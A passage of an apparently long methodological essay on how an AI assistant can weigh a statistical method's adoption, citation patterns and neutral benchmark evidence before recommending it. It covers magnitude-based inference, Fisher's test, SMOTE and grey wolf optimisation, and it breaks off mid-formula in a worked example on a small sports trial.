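*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, written by critics of surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, reports a similar pattern. In a network of 51 follow-up studies, supporters of the surgery cited one another heavily, while a paper that questioned its effectiveness received two citations. The comparison would be stronger if it accounted for how many of the studies could have cited that paper.

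Duyx and colleagues' swimming study made that adjustment, and its results were less worrying. Articles that concluded pools were linked to asthma received 42% of their possible citations, compared with 32% for articles that concluded there was no link. The difference was clearer after the researchers allowed for the type of article, but they found no clear effect when they went by the articles' data instead of the authors' conclusions.

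Self-citation was common in this field too, but there were two rival groups. One wrote 12 of the articles, 11 of which concluded that there was a link, and the other wrote nine, none of which did. Both cited themselves heavily, but of the 12 later articles that could have cited a large 2011 study with evidence against the link, 11 cited it. Duyx and colleagues suggest that bias was weak because the field was so small that everyone knew all the work and because both sides were well represented. If they are right, an assistant should worry more about a self-promoted method when no second group is testing it, whatever its self-citation rate.

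### What citations can't show

Some authors cite papers they seem not to have read. *Case study in major quotation errors* (Stang, Jonas and Poole, 2018) examined citations of a commentary that criticised the Newcastle–Ottawa scale, a checklist for judging the quality of observational studies. The commentary had 1,250 citations by the end of 2016. In a random sample of 100 citing papers, 96 were systematic reviews, and all but two of these reviews cited the commentary as support for using the scale. An assistant that read only the citing sentences would count these citations as endorsements, so it should also open the cited paper.

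Missing records can distort the count in either direction. When Wren and Georgescu downloaded PubMed's records in 2020, only 6 million of the 31 million listed any references, and most of those were recent. In such a database, an old method will appear to have lost users who are only missing from the data. The assistant should therefore name the database it searched and avoid comparing counts from different databases.

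People also stop citing methods once they become familiar. A researcher who runs Fisher's exact test will often just name it, while someone who tries a two-year-old test will usually cite the paper that introduced it. Comparing the two tests by citations would therefore understate how much more widely Fisher's is used, even after the assistant has removed every citation by the new test's developers.

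## Measuring how often the method is used

Researchers often name a familiar method without citing a source for it, so counting how often a method is named measures adoption better than counting citations. An assistant can get these counts from methods sections, trial registrations, software records and surveys, but each of these sources misses some users and can include people who never used the method.

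### Methods sections

For most methods, the best single record of use is the methods section of a paper, where authors describe what they did with their own data. The surest way to count is to read a sample of papers. *Bridging the methodological gap in multitrauma literature* covers 100 papers on patients with several severe injuries and finds an average of 12 statistical methods per paper. Propensity scores, which help researchers compare treatments that were not assigned at random, appear in 12% of the papers.

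Larger counts need an automatic search, and the result depends on which text the assistant can search. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports that 5.6% of academic works up to 2019 used AI methods according to their full text, but only 1.1% according to their abstracts. The abstracts also showed faster proportional growth. An assistant that searches only abstracts could therefore underestimate how common a method is and overestimate how fast its use is growing.

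Names can also make usage hard to count. *The Software Behind the Stats* (2025) describes an earlier count of statistical software that left out R, one of the most popular programs, because a single letter is not a useful search term. Magnitude-based inference (MBI) has gone by several names, so a search for it also needs to include "magnitude-based decisions" and any Bayesian description that authors adopted instead.

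Authors sometimes report their methods wrongly, but this seems to be a small problem. *Statistical Reporting Quality in Physical Medicine and Rehabilitation Journals* covers 433 rehabilitation articles, of which nine didn't identify their tests, eight gave a test the wrong name and three named tests that the authors hadn't used.

### Trial registrations and protocols

Researchers register a clinical trial to record its plan, ideally before it starts. Registrations can therefore show a method's use years before the results appear, and they include trials that nobody ever publishes. However, they show only what researchers planned, and many include little about statistics.

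For *Use of Bayesian approaches in oncology clinical trials* (2025), Lopez-Rey, Carot-Sans and colleagues searched ClinicalTrials.gov for cancer trials registered between 2004 and 2024. Of 84,850 trials, 538 mentioned Bayesian methods in the registry. A search of published articles and their reference lists found another 102, bringing the total to 640, or 0.75%. The registry search alone missed about one in six of these. The true share is probably higher than 0.75%, because some trials may have used Bayesian methods without mentioning them in either place.

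An assistant should count teams as well as trials. In the same data, one hospital, the MD Anderson Cancer Center, sponsored 212 of the 640 trials. Bayesian methods are too old and varied to have one developer group, but a similar pattern for a newer method would mean that its adoption depended heavily on one institution.

Registry entries often have larger gaps than this. White, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2022), in *An observational analysis of the trope "A p-value of < 0.05…"*, downloaded 28,008 studies from the Australian and New Zealand registry and found that only 34% had a completed statistical methods section. A few of these sections contained a single word, such as "SPSS", the name of a program. ClinicalTrials.gov has no such section, but results posted there often include the names of the tests used, which is how Baas and colleagues could count uses of Fisher's test. A full protocol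 usually has more detail than the registration, so an assistant should look for one before counting a trial as not using the method.

### Software downloads and imports

Download counts are easy to get but hard to interpret. Python's main package library logs every download, including those by automated services that copy the whole library to other servers. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) removed known bots before counting downloads. Even then, a download shows that someone obtained the software, not that they used it successfully, as Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI*. Automated tests may reinstall the same package many times, and installing one package often installs others that the user never asked for.

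This last effect can be very large. rOpenSci's *How to Assess Usage of your Package* (2025) found 436 packages that directly required curl, an R package for transferring data over the internet, and another 4,841 that required it through some other package. Someone who installs any of these also gets curl, perhaps without having heard of it.

Searching public code for lines that load a package measures actual use more closely, though it misses private code. It also can't distinguish between methods in the same package. The Python library SciPy, for example, includes both Fisher's test and Boschloo's, so a line that loads SciPy doesn't show which one the researcher ran. Searching for the two function names and comparing the counts would give a rough measure of their relative use among people who had both tests available. A package search would also have missed MBI's main users, who worked in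 spreadsheets.

Papers also mention the software they used, but not reliably. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (Mockus, 2026) describes an earlier sample of 90 biology articles, only 65% of which mentioned any software.

### Surveys of practitioners

Surveys can reach people who never publish, and can ask why they chose a method. For *Current practice on covariate adjustment and stratified analysis*, Wei, Mozumder and colleagues (2025) surveyed biostatisticians about how they adjust trial results for differences between patients. 81% said they merge subgroups that are too small to analyse, and 17% said they would decide how to handle such groups case by case instead of following rules set in advance, a practice that a paper's methods section might not reveal.

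But the survey reached people through a shared link, so nobody knows how many saw it and ignored it. Of the 122 who answered, 79% worked for drug or biotech companies. About 60% wrongly believed that certain adjusted and unadjusted analyses estimate the same quantity, although one of the survey's questions could be read in more than one way. People who misunderstand a method can still say whether they use it, but their answers about what it does for them are less reliable.

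Surveys may also measure intended rather than actual use. Thiel, Baumeister and colleagues (2026), in *Why is Regularization Underused?*, asked 606 people who analyse data at work about regularisation, a family of techniques that stop a statistical model from fitting noise. Participants came from an online recruitment site and read a short explanation of the techniques before answering. The main question was whether they intended to use regularisation in their next projects, which is poor evidence of whether they had used it in past ones.

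The survey is more useful for understanding why people adopt methods. People's intention to use a method was most strongly linked to how easy they thought it would be, and it also rose with how much those around them used the method or expected it to be used. A randomly assigned recommendation from experts, journals or peers made no detectable difference. If people act on their intentions, adoption reflects convenience and habit as well as merit.

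### Copied text, defaults and journal rules

The number of papers that use a test overstates how often researchers decided it was the best one. White and colleagues also compared the statistical methods sections of 111,731 papers in the journal *PLOS ONE*. A third contained at least one sentence that exactly matched a sentence in another paper. About 11% had a close match to the sentence "a p-value < 0.05 was considered statistically significant".

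Matching sentences are weak evidence of thoughtless analysis, because there are few ways to say that a team used a t-test. White and colleagues accept that standard wording can be adequate for simple studies. Matching whole sections are stronger evidence, but only 528 papers, or 0.5%, had one. An assistant should still count all these papers as using the test, since the researchers probably did run it. It should look for other evidence that they considered alternatives, such as a sentence explaining the choice.

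Exact matching will probably miss more copying from now on, because language models can reword a standard paragraph without changing the test it describes. The title of *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) indicates that these models now help with much of the literature.

Software defaults have a similar effect. *The software space of science* (2026) counts 329,080 mentions of SPSS, more than of any other program. SPSS reports Fisher's exact test automatically when a user requests a chi-squared test on a two-by-two table, so some researchers who report Fisher's test may have simply copied it from the output. An assistant could check by comparing how often users of different software report the test. A large gap between SPSS users and others doing similar studies would suggest that the default matters, though the two groups may also have had different training.

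Lack of software also limits how often a method is used. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) notes that some newer approaches to statistical inference are available in widely used packages, while e-value methods, another way to measure evidence, still cover a limited set of models. A method can also gain or lose users because of a journal's instructions, without anyone running a new test of it. In *Statistical Guidance to Authors at Top-Ranked Journals Across 22 Scientific Disciplines*, Hardwicke, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues found that 48% of 330 journals gave authors statistical guidance. All 15 journals in clinical medicine did so, but none in computer science or mathematics did.

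When people use a method because it is the default or because they copied it from others, that use still counts in full if the user wants to know what colleagues will recognise. It counts for much less if the user wants to know how many people judged the method the best choice.

### Choosing the denominator

A count of users means little without the number of studies that could have used the method. *Bayesian analysis in confirmatory clinical trials* found that the number of eligible Bayesian trials rose from seven in 2019 to 15 in 2024, but the total number of confirmatory trials may also have changed, so the rise alone doesn't show that the method became more common. In cancer research, half of the Bayesian trials that Lopez-Rey and colleagues found had started in the previous five years, but this reflected growth in the total number of cancer trials. The share that were Bayesian had been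 roughly flat since about 2012. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) gives the same warning about its own rising counts of papers.

The denominator should be the studies where the method could have been used, not all papers in the field. For an exact unconditional test, that means studies comparing a yes-or-no outcome in two independent groups. A study of blood pressure or a trial with three groups should be left out, because the test doesn't apply to it. The 0.75% figure for Bayesian cancer trials also needs care, because half of those trials used Bayesian methods to find a suitable dose. An assistant advising on dose-finding should calculate the Bayesian share of dose-finding trials alone, which is presumably much higher.

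The choice of denominator made a large difference for MBI. Welvaert (2019), a conference paper, found that 3.1% of the articles published in *Medicine and Science in Sports and Exercise* in 2018 used MBI. But MBI was promoted mainly for use in small samples, and 30% of the articles had more than 100 participants. About 34% had 20 or fewer. If all the MBI articles were in that group, the method's share of small studies would be 3.1/34, or about 9%.

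Whoever judges which studies are eligible should look only at each study's question and data, without knowing which method it used. Otherwise, they may be tempted to exclude a study because it used a different method. The assistant should also remove the developer group's papers from both the count of studies that used the method and the total number of eligible studies, because adoption means use by outsiders.

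### Two thousand citations and 75 hits

Welvaert also searched the Web of Science database for magnitude-based inference (MBI) in sports science and got 75 hits. The method's main paper, from 2009, had over 2,000 citations by then. Welvaert concluded that MBI appeared in only a small proportion of publications, but cautioned that, because of the gap between hits and citations, the hits might not reflect how often people used the method.

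The caution was justified, because Web of Science searches titles, abstracts and keywords and so misses papers that name MBI only in the methods section. Lohse and colleagues later reviewed 232 papers that used the method, about three times as many as the search found. The 2,000 citations overstate its use. The 2009 paper appears to be Hopkins and Batterham's general guide to statistics, which many researchers may have cited for advice unrelated to MBI. Neither number is a usable estimate of adoption. The 3.1% from reading one journal is better, though it covers a single year.

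Citations and use also diverge more generally. Mockus counted how many other software projects depend on a piece of scientific software and compared that number with the software's citations. The correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, among 137 projects matched through papers that name them, and 0.13 among 1,067 matched through publications the projects themselves list. Mockus warns against drawing strong conclusions from either figure because the links between papers and software are incomplete. Use by other programs also isn't the same as use by researchers, but the result gives no reason to treat citations as a measure of either.

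### The prominence ratio

The prominence ratio compares how often an assistant recommends a method with how often people use it. Suppose a method is eligible for 200 questions and an assistant recommends it in 60 of its answers, or 30%. Suppose also that 24 of 1,200 eligible papers used the method, or 2%.

prominence ratio = (60/200) / (24/1,200) = 0.30/0.02 = 15

The assistant recommends the method 15 times as often as researchers use it. Both shares come from samples, so the ratio needs an interval. The usual approach is to work with its logarithm, which has a standard error of

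√(1/60 − 1/200 + 1/24 − 1/1,200) ≈ 0.23

Dividing and multiplying 15 by e^(1.96 × 0.23), or about 1.57, gives a 95% interval of about 10 to 24. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 24 papers. Doubling the number of papers, with the same 2% share, would narrow the interval to about 11 to 21, while doubling the number of answers instead would barely change it.

The calculation assumes that the 200 answers are independent. If the designer asked 20 questions ten times each, answers to the same question would mostly agree and the true interval would be wider. The two shares are also comparable only if they are based on the same kind of choice. A paper may use a dozen methods while an answer recommends one or two, so the best comparison is between the assistant's first recommendation and the paper's main analysis.

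If no paper in the sample used the method, the ratio has no finite value, but the designer can still set a rough lower limit. If none of 1,200 papers used the method, the true share is probably below 3/1,200, or 0.25%, so an assistant that recommends it in 30% of answers has a ratio of at least about 120.

A ratio should always appear with the two shares behind it. A method that 0.1% of researchers use and 1.5% of answers recommend also has a ratio of 15, but few users would see it recommended. A test that accounts for 30% of actual use can't have a ratio above 3.3, even if the assistant recommends nothing else.

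New methods will often have high ratios simply because adoption takes time. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* lists a 1994 estimate that statistical techniques take four to six years from first publication to become highly cited. Some take much longer to reach users. *Dissemination of novel biostatistics methods* describes inverse-intensity weighting, which corrects for patients who visit a clinic more often when they are ill. The problem is common and statisticians designed the method in the early 2000s, but before 2016 only one study had used it as the main analysis. Citations can lag too, by months or years for software, according to *Best practices in software citation* (2026). For a two-year-old method, an assistant should report the age along with the ratio, and give more weight to recent registrations than to published papers.

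Assistants may also change how often researchers use a method, which is what their recommendations are measured against. Thiel and colleagues found that reading a recommendation had little effect by itself, but an assistant can also write the code, which removes much of the effort that seems to put people off. If researchers follow its advice, the ratio will fall towards 1 even though the advice hasn't improved. A designer can guard against this by using a fixed set of older papers for comparison as well as the latest ones.

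### Whose use counts

The hardest choice is which researchers to compare the assistant with. The grey wolf optimizer is common in applied engineering. Milošević and Ristić (2026), in *Bibliometric Analysis of Animal-Inspired Optimization Algorithms in Computer Science and Engineering*, examined 19,241 papers from 2004 to 2023. The grey wolf optimizer was the leading algorithm in four of the ten largest subject categories, although ant colony optimization was the most frequent algorithm keyword overall. Seyedali Mirjalili, the first author of the original grey wolf paper, co-wrote only 121 of the papers, so his own output can't explain the algorithm's popularity.

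These counts rely on keywords that authors chose, and a paper with "grey wolf" as a keyword might apply the algorithm, modify it or show that something else beats it. The search covered algorithms inspired by animals but had no terms for particle swarm optimisation or genetic algorithms, so it can't show what share of all optimisation studies use the grey wolf optimizer.

Many optimisation specialists reject the algorithm, for reasons like those of Camacho-Villalón and colleagues. The evidence for this is published critiques, and there seems to be no good count of how often specialists use it. Suppose, for illustration, that applied engineers use it in 12% of eligible studies and specialists in 0.5%, and that an assistant recommends it in 6% of answers. The assistant should then mention the algorithm more if it is compared with the engineers (a ratio of 0.5), but much less if it is compared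 with the specialists (a ratio of 12).

Neither specialists nor engineers are the obvious choice. Specialists know more about the alternatives, but some of them developed those alternatives. Engineers have real problems to solve, but they may have picked the algorithm because it was prominent. Subject categories won't separate the two groups cleanly, since the grey wolf optimizer came first in four categories and one of them was operations research, which probably includes many specialists.

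By default, the assistant should probably measure use among people who do the same kind of work as the user, because their use shows what the user's colleagues and reviewers will recognise. An engineer tuning a power network would get the figure for engineers, and a programmer choosing algorithms for a general optimisation library would get the figure for specialists. The designer should set this rule before calculating any ratios, to avoid picking whichever group gives the preferred answer. If the two groups' ratios fall on opposite sides of 1, the assistant shouldn't promote or demote the method based on use alone.

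## Judging whether the method is good

An engineer could use an exact adoption figure to judge what reviewers will recognise, but not whether the grey wolf optimizer would find a better design for a bridge. Popularity might still be a clue to merit if people tended to settle on the better methods. *Sustained software development, not number of citations or journal choice* (Gardner, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) checked this for software that analyses biological data, using accuracy rankings for 498 programs from 68 neutral comparisons. Citations, the authors' reputations, the journal's standing and the program's age were unreliable guides to accuracy. The number of code contributors and the number of revisions were slightly better, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.22. A follow-up, *A bioinformatician, computer scientist, and geneticist lead bioinformatic tool development* (2025), found no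 significant link between accuracy and the developers' academic field.

These programs had all attracted enough attention for someone to test them, so the result may not hold for programs that nobody has tried. But the result is no reason to treat a rarely cited method as poor.

Developers have a reason to report good results whether or not their method is good. This makes their reports less informative, but it doesn't make the method worse. An assistant should therefore start with the evidence that depends least on who produced it, looking first for a mathematical proof, then a neutral comparison, then a replication by outsiders, and finally the developers' own tests.

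### Proofs and exact calculations

A proof comes first because any mathematician can check it, whoever wrote it, but it settles only the question it addresses. Fisher's exact test provably keeps its false-alarm rate under the stated limit, but another test may do the same and have more power. Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier warn in *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* (2017) that theory is often of little help with complex real problems because it usually needs unrealistic assumptions about the data.

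Sometimes an exact calculation can replace trust in the developers. For the researcher with 34 patients in each group, every test amounts to a list of the results that it counts as significant. If the true survival rates are p and q, the chance of getting a survivors in one group and b in the other is

C(34, a) pᵃ(1 − p)³⁴⁻ᵃ × C(34, b) qᵇ(1 − q)³⁴⁻ᵇ

where C(34, a) is the number of ways to choose a patients from 34. Adding this up over the test's list gives its power, or its false-alarm rate if p and q are equal. An assistant that can run code could do this for Fisher's test and the integer-programming test at the survival rates the researcher expects. It would then no longer have to rely on the average power that the new test's developers reported.

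Equivalence results, like Weyland's proof about harmony search, let an assistant apply what is known about an old method to a new one. In *Framework for identifying the equivalence between Nature-Inspired Metaheuristics*, Fister, Hozjan and colleagues (2026) object that critics often declare one algorithm to be another without running experiments. They count two algorithms as equivalent only if their solutions and the paths their candidates take during the search match to within 1% on a similarity measure. Their software starts both algorithms from the same candidates and adjusts the settings of one to imitate the other. On a simple bowl-shaped problem, they found it hard or even impossible to match well-known algorithms closely with limited computing power.

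This standard is very strict, since two algorithms could share every important idea and still take different paths. An engineer can't tell from either side's evidence which algorithm works better, so someone has to test them.

### What makes a comparison neutral

Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, set three conditions for a neutral comparison. Its main purpose must be to compare methods, not to introduce a new one. Its authors must be reasonably neutral, and they must choose the methods, data sets and measures of success rationally.

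They then surveyed seven journals from 2010 to 2012 and found 55 articles that used real data to compare ways of sorting cases into categories. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none concluded that the new method was worse than existing ones, though roughly a third concluded only that it performed about as well. The remaining 12 articles compared existing methods, and five of them found no clear winner. The researchers acknowledge that deciding what counted as a win was subjective.

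Neutral comparisons are still scarce. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, examined 115 biostatistics articles from 2023 that tested methods on real or simulated data. Of these, 106 proposed a method and tested it in the same article. Both journals surveyed ask for new methodology, which probably raises the figure, but an assistant will often find no neutral comparison.

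The 2017 article by Boulesteix and colleagues proposes levels of evidence for comparisons on real data, modelled on those used in medicine. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. reviews that combine high-quality neutral comparisons
2. single neutral comparisons
3. reviews that combine non-neutral comparisons but leave out the results for the authors' preferred methods
4. results for the other methods in a single non-neutral comparison
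5. expert opinion, and results for the preferred method in a non-neutral comparison.

The fourth level is useful when no neutral study exists. If a paper introduces method C and compares it with A and B, its authors have no obvious reason to favour A over B. But they may not have spent much effort on either, so both could look worse than they are. The levels apply only where real data can show which method did best, as in prediction. They don't cover significance tests, because nobody knows whether the effect in a real data set is genuine.

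A neutral comparison can also be too small. Suppose two methods differ by 3 percentage points in their average error rate, and this difference varies between data sets with a standard deviation of 7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need about

((1.96 + 0.84) × 7/3)² ≈ 43 data sets.

The median in the 12 pure comparisons from the 2013 survey was five.

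### A benchmark of 294 optimisation programs

Testing is easier in optimisation, where researchers can use artificial problems with known solutions. In *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics*, Vermetten, Doerr and colleagues (2024) compared 282 programs from four public libraries with 12 established ones. They ran each program on 24 standard functions with 2, 5, 10 and 20 variables, using ten versions of each function and five runs per version, for a total of 1,411,200 runs. In each run, a program could try up to 10,000 solutions per variable.

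Programs get a higher main score in their tests if they get close to the best solution early. A program scores 0 if it stays at least 100 above the lowest possible value for the whole run, and 1 if it is within 0.00000001 of that value throughout. The scale is logarithmic, so a program that stayed 0.001 above the lowest value for the whole run would score 0.5.

Many programs did badly. On one function, more than 30% of them scored at least 10% worse than random search, which tries solutions at random. A few did worse than random search on every two-variable function, probably because their code was faulty. BIPOP-CMA-ES, a modern evolution strategy, did best overall. Cuckoo search also did especially well, despite the criticism that it isn't new.

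The ranking depended on what the user needed. An algorithm called multiBFGS was among the top three in 26 of the 96 combinations of function and number of variables, but ranked 14th on average loss. JADE made the top three in six combinations but ranked third on average loss, which makes it a safer choice for an unfamiliar problem. Even between two programs for the same algorithm, L-SHADE, one was better in short runs and the other in long runs on problems with more variables.

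The benchmark has some limits. Vermetten and colleagues ran every program with its default settings, and their artificial functions may not resemble a bridge-design problem. BIPOP-CMA-ES also came from a software package that four of the benchmark's five authors had helped write. Vermetten and colleagues have published all their code and data, so other researchers can check whether this connection gave BIPOP-CMA-ES an advantage.

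Earlier research that they cite also shows why the choice of test problems matters. Many metaphor-based algorithms tend to search near the centre of the range of possible solutions, so problems whose best solution is there make them look better than they are.

### Replication by outsiders

When outsiders rerun a developer's code and get the same result, they show that the developer reported it accurately, but not that the method would do well on other problems. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, tested both. They chose two pairs of new methods, each pair designed for the same task, and first reran the original tests. The numbers didn't match exactly, but all four methods again performed well.

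They then tested each method with the data sets, competitors and measures that its rival's developers had used. Three of the four methods did worse. Changing the data had the largest effect, even for two methods that group cancer patients into subtypes, whose developers had both taken their data from the same public archive.

The exception was NEMO, one of the cancer methods, which also performed well on its rival's test. Its developers had originally tested it on a benchmark they had already published, so they had less room to choose a test that suited it. NEMO's success on the rival's test is better evidence than another favourable paper from its developers would be, though it doesn't prove that the method is generally good.

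Nießl and colleagues also warn that they may have made some methods look worse than they are, because they knew less about the settings than the developers did. Ordinary users also know less about the settings, so a test by non-experts may still be the better guide to what a user can expect.

### What a developer's favourable result is worth

In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) measured how well independent comparisons supported developers' claims about methods for cleaning up raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA at about 450,000 places. In 27 studies, they found 19 pairs of methods that had been compared both in the paper introducing the newer method and in at least one later paper by people who had developed neither.

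In the papers that introduced the newer methods, the newer method won 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%). In later neutral comparisons, it won 49.5 of 77 (64.3%), with ties counted as half. Both sets compare the same pairs of methods, so developers choosing older rivals than the neutral papers did can't explain the gap. Newer methods were better on average, but not nearly as often as their developers reported.

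Buchka and colleagues also counted separate tests within papers, which gave them 28 pairs of methods to compare. The newer method beat the older one in 83.2% of 164 tests in the papers that introduced it, and in 61.2% of 667 neutral tests. Developers evidently report some losses, even when they rank their own method first overall.

The study covers one narrow kind of software, and the researchers didn't search the literature systematically. The person who scored the papers knew which were neutral and expected new methods to do better in the papers that introduced them. Many of the comparisons overlap, so the researchers couldn't calculate a reliable margin of error.

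These figures can still give a rough idea of how much a favourable report should change an assistant's mind. Suppose a new method has a 64.3% chance of being better than an older one, where "better" means that it would win a neutral comparison. Suppose also that developers report a win 99% of the time when their method is better and 87% of the time when it isn't. After a favourable report, the chance that the method is better is

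(0.643 × 0.99) / (0.643 × 0.99 + 0.357 × 0.87) = 0.637 / 0.947 ≈ 67%.

The report raises the chance that the method is better by only about three percentage points. The 99% and 87% are illustrative rates that nobody has measured, chosen so that favourable reports make up 94.7% of the total, as Buchka and colleagues observed. Other pairs of rates would also fit, but they would barely change the answer. If developers always reported a win when their method was better, the chance would be 0.643/0.947, or 68%, which is the highest possible value. If they reported wins equally often whether or not their method was better, it would stay at 64.3%.

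Results on separate tests are stronger evidence because developers' methods lose more of them. The same calculation with 61.2% and 83.2% gives a maximum of 74%. A developer's report that its own method lost could be stronger evidence still. With the illustrative rates, it would lower the chance from 64.3% to about 12%, although this figure depends heavily on those rates.

Researchers working on SMOTE and related methods have shown similar optimism on a larger scale. SMOTE helps computers learn to recognise rare cases, such as fraud, by creating artificial examples between pairs of real ones. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) examined 69 studies that proposed methods for this kind of problem, many of them variants of SMOTE. In 68, the authors concluded that their own method was the best overall. The exception was the only study whose authors had registered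 their plan in advance.

Part of the explanation is how developers chose their settings. In 35 of 71 studies, they picked the settings, or the number of artificial examples, based on results from the same data they used for the final test. In one case, they chose the best of 294 configurations for the new method but only the best of two for SMOTE. Choosing settings this way favours the new method even if nobody intends it to.

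### Why heavy discounting would be a mistake

An assistant should treat a favourable report from a method's developers as weak evidence for the method, not as evidence against it. The newer method won nearly two-thirds of Buchka and colleagues' neutral comparisons, so an assistant that ignored developers' recommendations and always sided with the older method would usually have been wrong.

SMOTE is a good example. Its inventors first made the case for it in 2002, using nine data sets. In 2019 Kovács, who had no stake in the result, confirmed their basic claim by testing 85 methods of this kind on 104 data sets. On average, SMOTE did better than leaving the data unchanged with all four types of classifier and on all four measures. With a decision tree, for example, it raised the average AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random rare case above a random common one, from 0.812 to 0.881.

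In Intharah and colleagues' benchmark, SMOTE beat doing nothing in 83.5% of comparisons on a measure that depends on the cut-off for calling a case rare, but in only 49.7% on AUC. With two stronger types of classifier, adjusting the cut-off worked better than SMOTE on the first measure. Kovács's benchmark didn't include that simple alternative. Even a large neutral comparison that omits the best alternative can therefore make a method look more useful than it is.

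Kovács's results also suggest that good methods can be overlooked. Intharah and colleagues chose 76 papers for their review largely because they were highly cited or had appeared in leading journals or conferences. Only two of Kovács's ten best methods were among them. Overlooking the other eight made little difference in this case, because the best method for each type of classifier beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009 in average AUC.

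### When no neutral test exists

If a method is only a year or two old, the developers' own tests may be the only ones available. An assistant can first look for papers in which other people compare their own methods with it. If two such papers also compare it with the user's current method, they provide evidence at the fourth level.

An assistant that can run code could also do a small test on data like the user's. It should choose the data, the measure of success and the competing methods before seeing any results, and include a very simple method as a baseline. Each method should get the same amount of tuning. In the 2017 article, Boulesteix and colleagues also suggest hiding the methods' names when deciding whether a surprisingly bad result needs checking for errors. Otherwise, people tend to look for bugs in the method they like and accept bad results from the others.

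Researchers can make such tests easier by sharing them. Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, propose a public collection of simulated data to which anyone can add a method, a new kind of data or a new measure. Developers would then test their methods on problems that other people had designed. To stop one group from skewing the collection at the start, rival groups could build it together. Bartoš and colleagues demonstrate the idea with methods that correct for journals' preference for publishing statistically significant results.

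If none of this is possible, the assistant is left with roughly the starting chance that a new method in that field is good. The 64.3% is a reasonable first guess for similar software, but there is no reason to expect the same figure for psychotherapy or bridge design.

### Checking the critics

Critics of a method have often developed another one, and then their tests need the same scrutiny. If the developers of method C report that it beats B, they are judging their own method, even though their paper looks like independent criticism of B. By the calculation above, their report raises the chance that C is better only from about 64% to 67%. Among the studies that Intharah and colleagues examined, a method that came first in its own paper ranked below the new proposal in every later paper that included it. Each winner later lost in the same way, so those results can't all be taken at face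 value.

Organisers of benchmarks can also have a stake in the results. František Bartoš helped develop RoBMA, one of the methods in the living benchmark's demonstration. RoBMA was the only method that did well on a measure of how informative a significant result is about whether an effect is real. Bartoš and his colleagues had added that measure. It is a sensible measure, and they took the simulated data from other people's earlier studies and published everything needed to check the result. An assistant can report RoBMA's success, but should count it as a developer's result until outsiders confirm it.

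Critics' interests matter less for a proof like Weyland's than for a test in which the critics chose the problems and set up the method they were criticising. One solution is for experts on both sides to run the comparison together. Boulesteix and colleagues note that specialists in splines and fractional polynomials, two rival ways of fitting curves, have done this.

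## Deciding what to tell the user

An assistant should check who wrote about a method, how many outsiders use it and how it does in neutral tests. Which of these findings should shape its answer depends on what the user wants to know.

A user who asks "How do sports scientists analyse small trials?" is asking for a survey of the field, so the assistant should give each method space roughly in proportion to its adoption. A method that appears in 3% of eligible studies might get one sentence in a long answer and none in a short one. The prominence ratio shows whether the assistant does this across many answers.

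When a user asks "Which test should I use?", the assistant should recommend one based on its merit and how well it fits the user's data. How widely the test is used matters only where it affects the user, for example because a reviewer will want an unfamiliar test explained.

When a user asks about one named method, as in "Is magnitude-based inference any good?", the assistant should answer fully, however rare the method is, because a user who gets a dismissive answer may turn to the developers' website. The assistant should also say early how widely the method is used by people other than its developers, and who has tested it.

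### From the checks to an action

The assistant can then work through five steps:

1. Decide which kind of request this is, and ask the user if the answer would differ.
2. Define the studies where the method could be used, given the user's design and sample size.
3. Record the method's adoption among outsiders and the results of outsiders' tests, with dates.
4. Choose an action from the table below.
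5. Change the shakiest assumption, such as whether former students count as outsiders, and tell the user if the action changes.

| Adoption | Outsiders' tests favourable | Outsiders' tests unfavourable | Few or no outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Recommend it as the default | Say that colleagues will expect it, explain the problem and recommend something better | Offer it as the usual choice, and say that its popularity isn't evidence of merit |
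| Rare | Recommend it where it fits, and help the user justify it to reviewers | Leave it out unless the user asks, then explain the problem | Mention it as something to try alongside an established method |

Fisher's exact test is common but is known to have low power, while the integer-programming test is rare and supported only by its developers' results. Any line between common and rare is arbitrary, so a designer should fix one before looking at particular methods. With a cut-off of 10%, magnitude-based inference (MBI) would count as rare even among small studies in sports science, where its share was at most about 9%. It could count as common with a cut-off of 5%, but the assistant wouldn't recommend it in either case.

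### Ten athletes per group

A sports scientist has ten athletes in each of two groups, has read that MBI suits small samples, and asks whether to use it. A good answer might read:

> Magnitude-based inference isn't a good choice for this trial. I'd report the difference between the groups with a 95% confidence interval, without labelling the result "possibly" or "likely" beneficial. Will Hopkins and Alan Batterham developed the method with small samples in mind, and hundreds of sports science papers have used it, but it is still a minority choice, used in about 3% of one leading journal's articles in 2018. Some sports science journals have stopped accepting it, so I'd check your target journal's policy. Outside statisticians found that with ten people per group and the usual settings, it gives a "likely" effect in about one in six trials of a treatment that does nothing. Hopkins replies that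 only "very likely" results should count as decisive. If you follow that rule, you are running a minimal-effects test at the 5% level, and you can call it that. The bigger problem is the sample. If you measure each athlete once, a standard test will detect even a large effect only about 40% of the time. Measuring everyone before and after the treatment could roughly double that, if your measurement is repeatable. I also suggest choosing one main outcome, and the smallest change that would matter, before you start. If you can't recruit more athletes, you could present the trial as a pilot study. If you mainly want to know what works for one athlete, I'd test that athlete repeatedly with and without the treatment.

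The 40% comes from Lohse and colleagues, and the benefit of measuring twice follows from the width of the confidence interval. If the standard deviation among athletes is 1 and the variance of the outcome is v, a 95% interval for two groups of ten extends on each side of the observed difference by

2.10 × √(2v/10)

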